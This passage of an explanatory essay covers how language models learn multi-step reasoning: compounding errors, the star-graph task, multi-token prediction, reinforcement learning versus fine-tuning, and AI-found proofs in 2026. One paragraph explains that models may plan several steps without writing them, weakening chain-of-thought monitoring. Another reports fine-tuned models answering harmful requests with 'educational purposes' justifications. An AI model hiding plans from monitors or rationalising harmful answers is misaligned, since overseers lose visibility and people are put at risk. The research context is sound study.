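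Malach's theorem guarantees only that a suitable data set exists. A person or a program still has to produce the written steps, which can take a lot of work, and for an unsolved problem nobody knows the steps.

### Do errors pile up?

A longer chain also gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that 1,000 steps all succeed is almost zero. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has made this argument against language models.

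The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that if a model predicts each step accurately, software can check its work, go back after a mistake and try again. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps, about 0.1% of steps remain wrong, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time. The success rate falls to 37% only when the chain reaches about 1,000 steps.

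The calculation also counts any departure from one correct text as a failure, although a model can usually word a valid argument in many ways. The risk of error varies from token to token. The chains of thought that Xu, Yu and colleagues collected from Qwen3-32B averaged over 7,000 tokens, and the model was nearly certain of most of them. Given one right and one wrong chain, the model's average confidence over all tokens identified the right one 72% of the time, while its confidence on just the 100 least certain tokens did so 78% of the time. Chains seem to succeed or fail at a fairly small number of difficult points.

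Errors can pile up in imitation learning, where a model copies recorded actions, because one mistake can lead to situations that the recordings never covered. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a learner makes its first mistake with a probability of 1% per step and never recovers. It spends an average of about 2 steps off course in a task of 20 steps, and about 7 in a task of 40. If it recovered after each mistake, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. In 2011, Ross and Bagnell published one remedy with Geoffrey Gordon, in which the learner acts and an expert then labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions.

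Error rates per step can also be far below 1%. Malach's multiplication network had a window of 307 tokens for the problem and its working. It got 96.9% of problems right, which over about that many tokens implies roughly one mistake in 10,000 tokens, with no chance to correct them. Where a model can see the results of its actions, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, a mistake is even less likely to ruin a long sequence.

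### The star graph

The argument about errors piling up depends on training producing a model whose individual steps are mostly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where training fails to do this. The task uses a star graph, which has a central node with several arms of equal length. The model is given a shuffled list of the graph's connections, along with the central node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the central node to that end node.

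For example, the arms might be 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→2→8, with 8 as the goal. The right answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. Working backwards makes this easy. The only connection into 8 comes from 2, and the only connection into 2 comes from 5, which is next to the centre.

Ordinary next-token training lets the model predict most of the labels without looking ahead. When the label is 2, the input already contains the correct 5, so the model only has to find the connection that starts at 5. It can predict the 8 in the same way. Only the choice between 3 and 5 at the centre requires looking ahead, and this shortcut doesn't help there.

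Once the model has learned the shortcut, it must learn the whole backward search from a single label per example. A partly correct search predicts that label no better than guessing, as with a nearly correct subset in the parity problem. If the search has five steps and the model could perform any of ten operations at each, only one of the 100,000 combinations does better than guessing.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples until the networks fitted every one. On new graphs of the same size and shape, the networks chose an arm at random, so they were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, and Mamba, a network with a different design, also failed. When the researchers gave the networks the first node of a randomly chosen arm, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it didn't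 lead to the goal.

The task itself was not too hard, since networks that learned to write the path in reverse solved it. In reverse, each step has only one possible answer. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) later reported the same failure. Its networks learned the easy nodes, but on new graphs they still chose the first node on the path at chance level.

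### Why predicting several tokens ahead helps

Training a network to predict more than one token ahead can prevent this failure. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026) gave a network extra outputs for later tokens and averaged the cross-entropy over all the outputs. After training, they used only the ordinary next-token output. On star graphs with two arms of five nodes, a network that learned to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples. A network trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50%, however many examples it had.

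The extra labels may help by blocking the shortcut, since the model has to predict the second node on the path before it has seen the first. But Huang and colleagues also tried a tree that branches at every step, where the shortcut doesn't work anyway, and predicting further ahead still helped in most settings.

A fuller explanation comes from an analysis of a two-layer network on the smallest version of the task, a path of three nodes. At the centre node, the network has to predict the middle node, and its extra output has to predict the end node. The end node is already in the input as the goal, so the extra label trains the first layer to read it from there. The second layer can then learn to find the connection that leads into the goal, which gives the middle node. With next-token training alone, neither layer gets a clear signal to improve, because reading the goal doesn't help until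 the second layer can use it, and the second layer can't learn to use it until the first layer reads it.

A larger network with eight layers showed the same backward pattern. The benefits extended to 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that a list of conditions is met. Accuracy on 3-SAT rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% when the network learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

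### How far can a model plan without writing?

Next-token training doesn't always fail on star graphs. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models on graphs with shorter arms and asked only for the first node on the path. They counted a model as able to plan to a given depth if it did detectably better than chance.

| Model | How it learned the task | Deepest search |
|---|---|---|
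| Small transformer | Training from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on final answers | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the input, with reasoning switched off | 7 steps |
| Models that wrote out the backward search | Fine-tuning on written steps | 20 steps, the most tested |

GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a network with 1.6 million weights. The versions with written steps reached 20 steps after just 20 weight updates.

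The limit is mainly in discovering a method, and less in carrying it out. GPT-4o was still guessing after fine-tuning directly on six-step problems, but after fine-tuning on five-step problems it could solve some with eight steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to search at least 15 steps deep in a single pass because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones.

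This matters for safety because developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading a model's chain of thought, which is more likely to work if models have to write down any long plan. Star graphs are weak evidence that they have to, because a model that has learned a strategy from easier problems or from written steps may later be able to use it without writing out the steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained a small transformer to do this for up to six steps.

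### Reinforcement learning as cross-entropy on the model's own answers

Written steps let a model learn to solve hard problems, but people can't write them for every problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps and a final answer, and software gives it a reward, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The basic method uses nearly the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning. The aim is to increase the expected reward, which is the sum of p(y) × r(y) over all possible answers y, where p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y and r(y) is its reward. The slope of p(y) equals p(y) times the slope of log p(y). The slope of the expected reward is therefore

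sum of p(y) × r(y) × (slope of log p(y))

Weighting by p(y) is the same as averaging over answers the model writes. Cross-entropy is −log p(y), so the method is to sample an answer, compute the cross-entropy gradient as if that answer were the label, and multiply the gradient by the reward.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three answers, and only the last is right. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient for the three scores is (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) every time. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the right answer in 20% of its attempts and gets no reward for the others. The average gradient is then (0.1, 0.06, −0.16), which has the same direction but is a fifth of the size. If the right answer had a probability of one in a million, the model would almost never produce it. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that already succeeds occasionally,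 and pretraining can produce such a model.

The labels now come from checking the result, so nobody has to write the steps as long as something can do the checking. The model also trains on text that follows its own earlier tokens, including mistakes, so it can learn to recover from the situations it gets into. This is similar to the remedy in imitation learning, but a reward replaces the expert.

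Practical versions also learn from failures. In a popular method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer's weight is its reward minus the average reward for the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one gets a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The negative weight makes the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

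Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Generalization of SFT* that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning that rewards only the given answer and divides the reward by the answer's probability. This gives the most weight to answers that are least probable under the model. They cancelled this effect by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability. Across five mathematics tests, a small Qwen model averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after the modified version.

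The modified loss is no longer lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. If 70% of otherwise identical examples have one label and 30% have another, the loss is lowest when the model gives the more common label a probability of 100%. That may suit mathematics problems with one right answer, but it would be a poor way to train a model to forecast the weather, where the probabilities need to be accurate.

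### Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The slogan for this dispute comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning. One of their tests was a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning did well under the old rule and badly under the new one. Models that then had reinforcement learning did better under the new rule.

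Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the test and traced much of the failure to the training data. Every training example stated the same rule, so the models could ignore the stated rule without increasing their loss. To check whether they did, the researchers stated a new rule in the question but graded the answers by the old one. Most of the fine-tuned models scored about as well as they had in training, so they were still following the old rule.

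This is shortcut learning, and more varied data largely fixed it. When the value of the face cards changed from one training example to the next, fine-tuned models learned to read the rule. Adding written reasoning helped with harder versions, such as games with five cards. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning. But the written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuned models were partly learning to copy the results of reinforcement learning.

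Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised a different objection in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight answers per question, while fine-tuning typically used one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 sets of other questions covering subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics.

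| Training | Source of the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | 43.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one right answer per question | A larger model | 34.9 |
| | The model after reinforcement learning | 38.7 |
| | 70% from that model, 30% from the larger one | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuning, as many answers as reinforcement learning used | A larger model | 36.7 |
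| | The model after reinforcement learning | 43.7 |
| | 90% from that model, 10% from the larger one | 44.4 |

Fine-tuning caught up when the amount of data was matched. Its small lead in the last row is within the margin of error. The matched data contained about 138,000 answers, about 98,000 of them wrong. Including the wrong answers still helped, possibly because many contained correct intermediate steps. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of answers, with the same total amount of computing, gave worse results, so the variety of answers mattered. Hou and colleagues found that the larger sets covered more of the rarely used solution methods, and that models trained on them used those methods more often on new questions.

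The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. Answers from the larger model raised the score by only 2.9 points even when the number of answers was the same. Fine-tuning caught up with reinforcement learning only when most of its data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so Hou and colleagues' results don't show that fine-tuning could replace it.

The averages probably also reflect whether the models gave answers in the form the testing software expected, not just how well they reasoned. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one answer per question from the larger model scored 1.1%. Guessing would give roughly 10%, which suggests that the software often couldn't find the model's answer.

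Conclusions about reasoning can also depend on how long a model is trained. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on long written solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects during training. Scores often fell at first and then recovered. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-14B rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3% after eight passes through the data. The gain after one pass was much smaller. Even training on solutions to the Countdown game raised the score to 53.0%, perhaps because they showed the model how to check its work and abandon a failed attempt.

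These gains depended on good solutions and a capable model. Fine-tuning on a lower-quality set of solutions reduced the GPQA-Diamond score to 38.4%, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions without learning their useful habits. Training on long solutions also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes".

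Cross-entropy training on suitable answers can generalise as well as reinforcement learning, so the slogan is wrong as a claim about the two losses. Reinforcement learning's practical advantage is that it produces many varied answers of this kind, at a level the model can learn from, without anyone writing them.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

By the end of 2026, language models were solving problems that nobody had solved before, so the solutions could not have been in their training data. One concerned 3-SAT, the puzzle that Huang and colleagues used as a test. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many other results in computer science relied, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026), and Anthropic posted its own refutation.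 Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal version of its model Claude found the core of the method with no human input. OpenAI's refutation included a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument, a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). People contributed more to other results. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided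 the team of AI agents that Google DeepMind used to prove one case of that number theory conjecture.

Each of these proofs is a long chain of dependent steps that a single uncorrected error can ruin. The proofs show that systems built on language models can carry out original reasoning, whatever the limits on what a single prediction can compute.

The companies have not released these models, and much less is public about how they trained them. The best-documented training method for a reasoning model is that of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from 2025. Its developers used GRPO to train a pretrained language model on problems whose answers software can check. Proof checkers would suit this method well because they can determine definitively whether each attempt is valid. But a finished proof doesn't show whether the model that found it was trained with a proof checker, or how much of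 its ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or the number of attempts it made.
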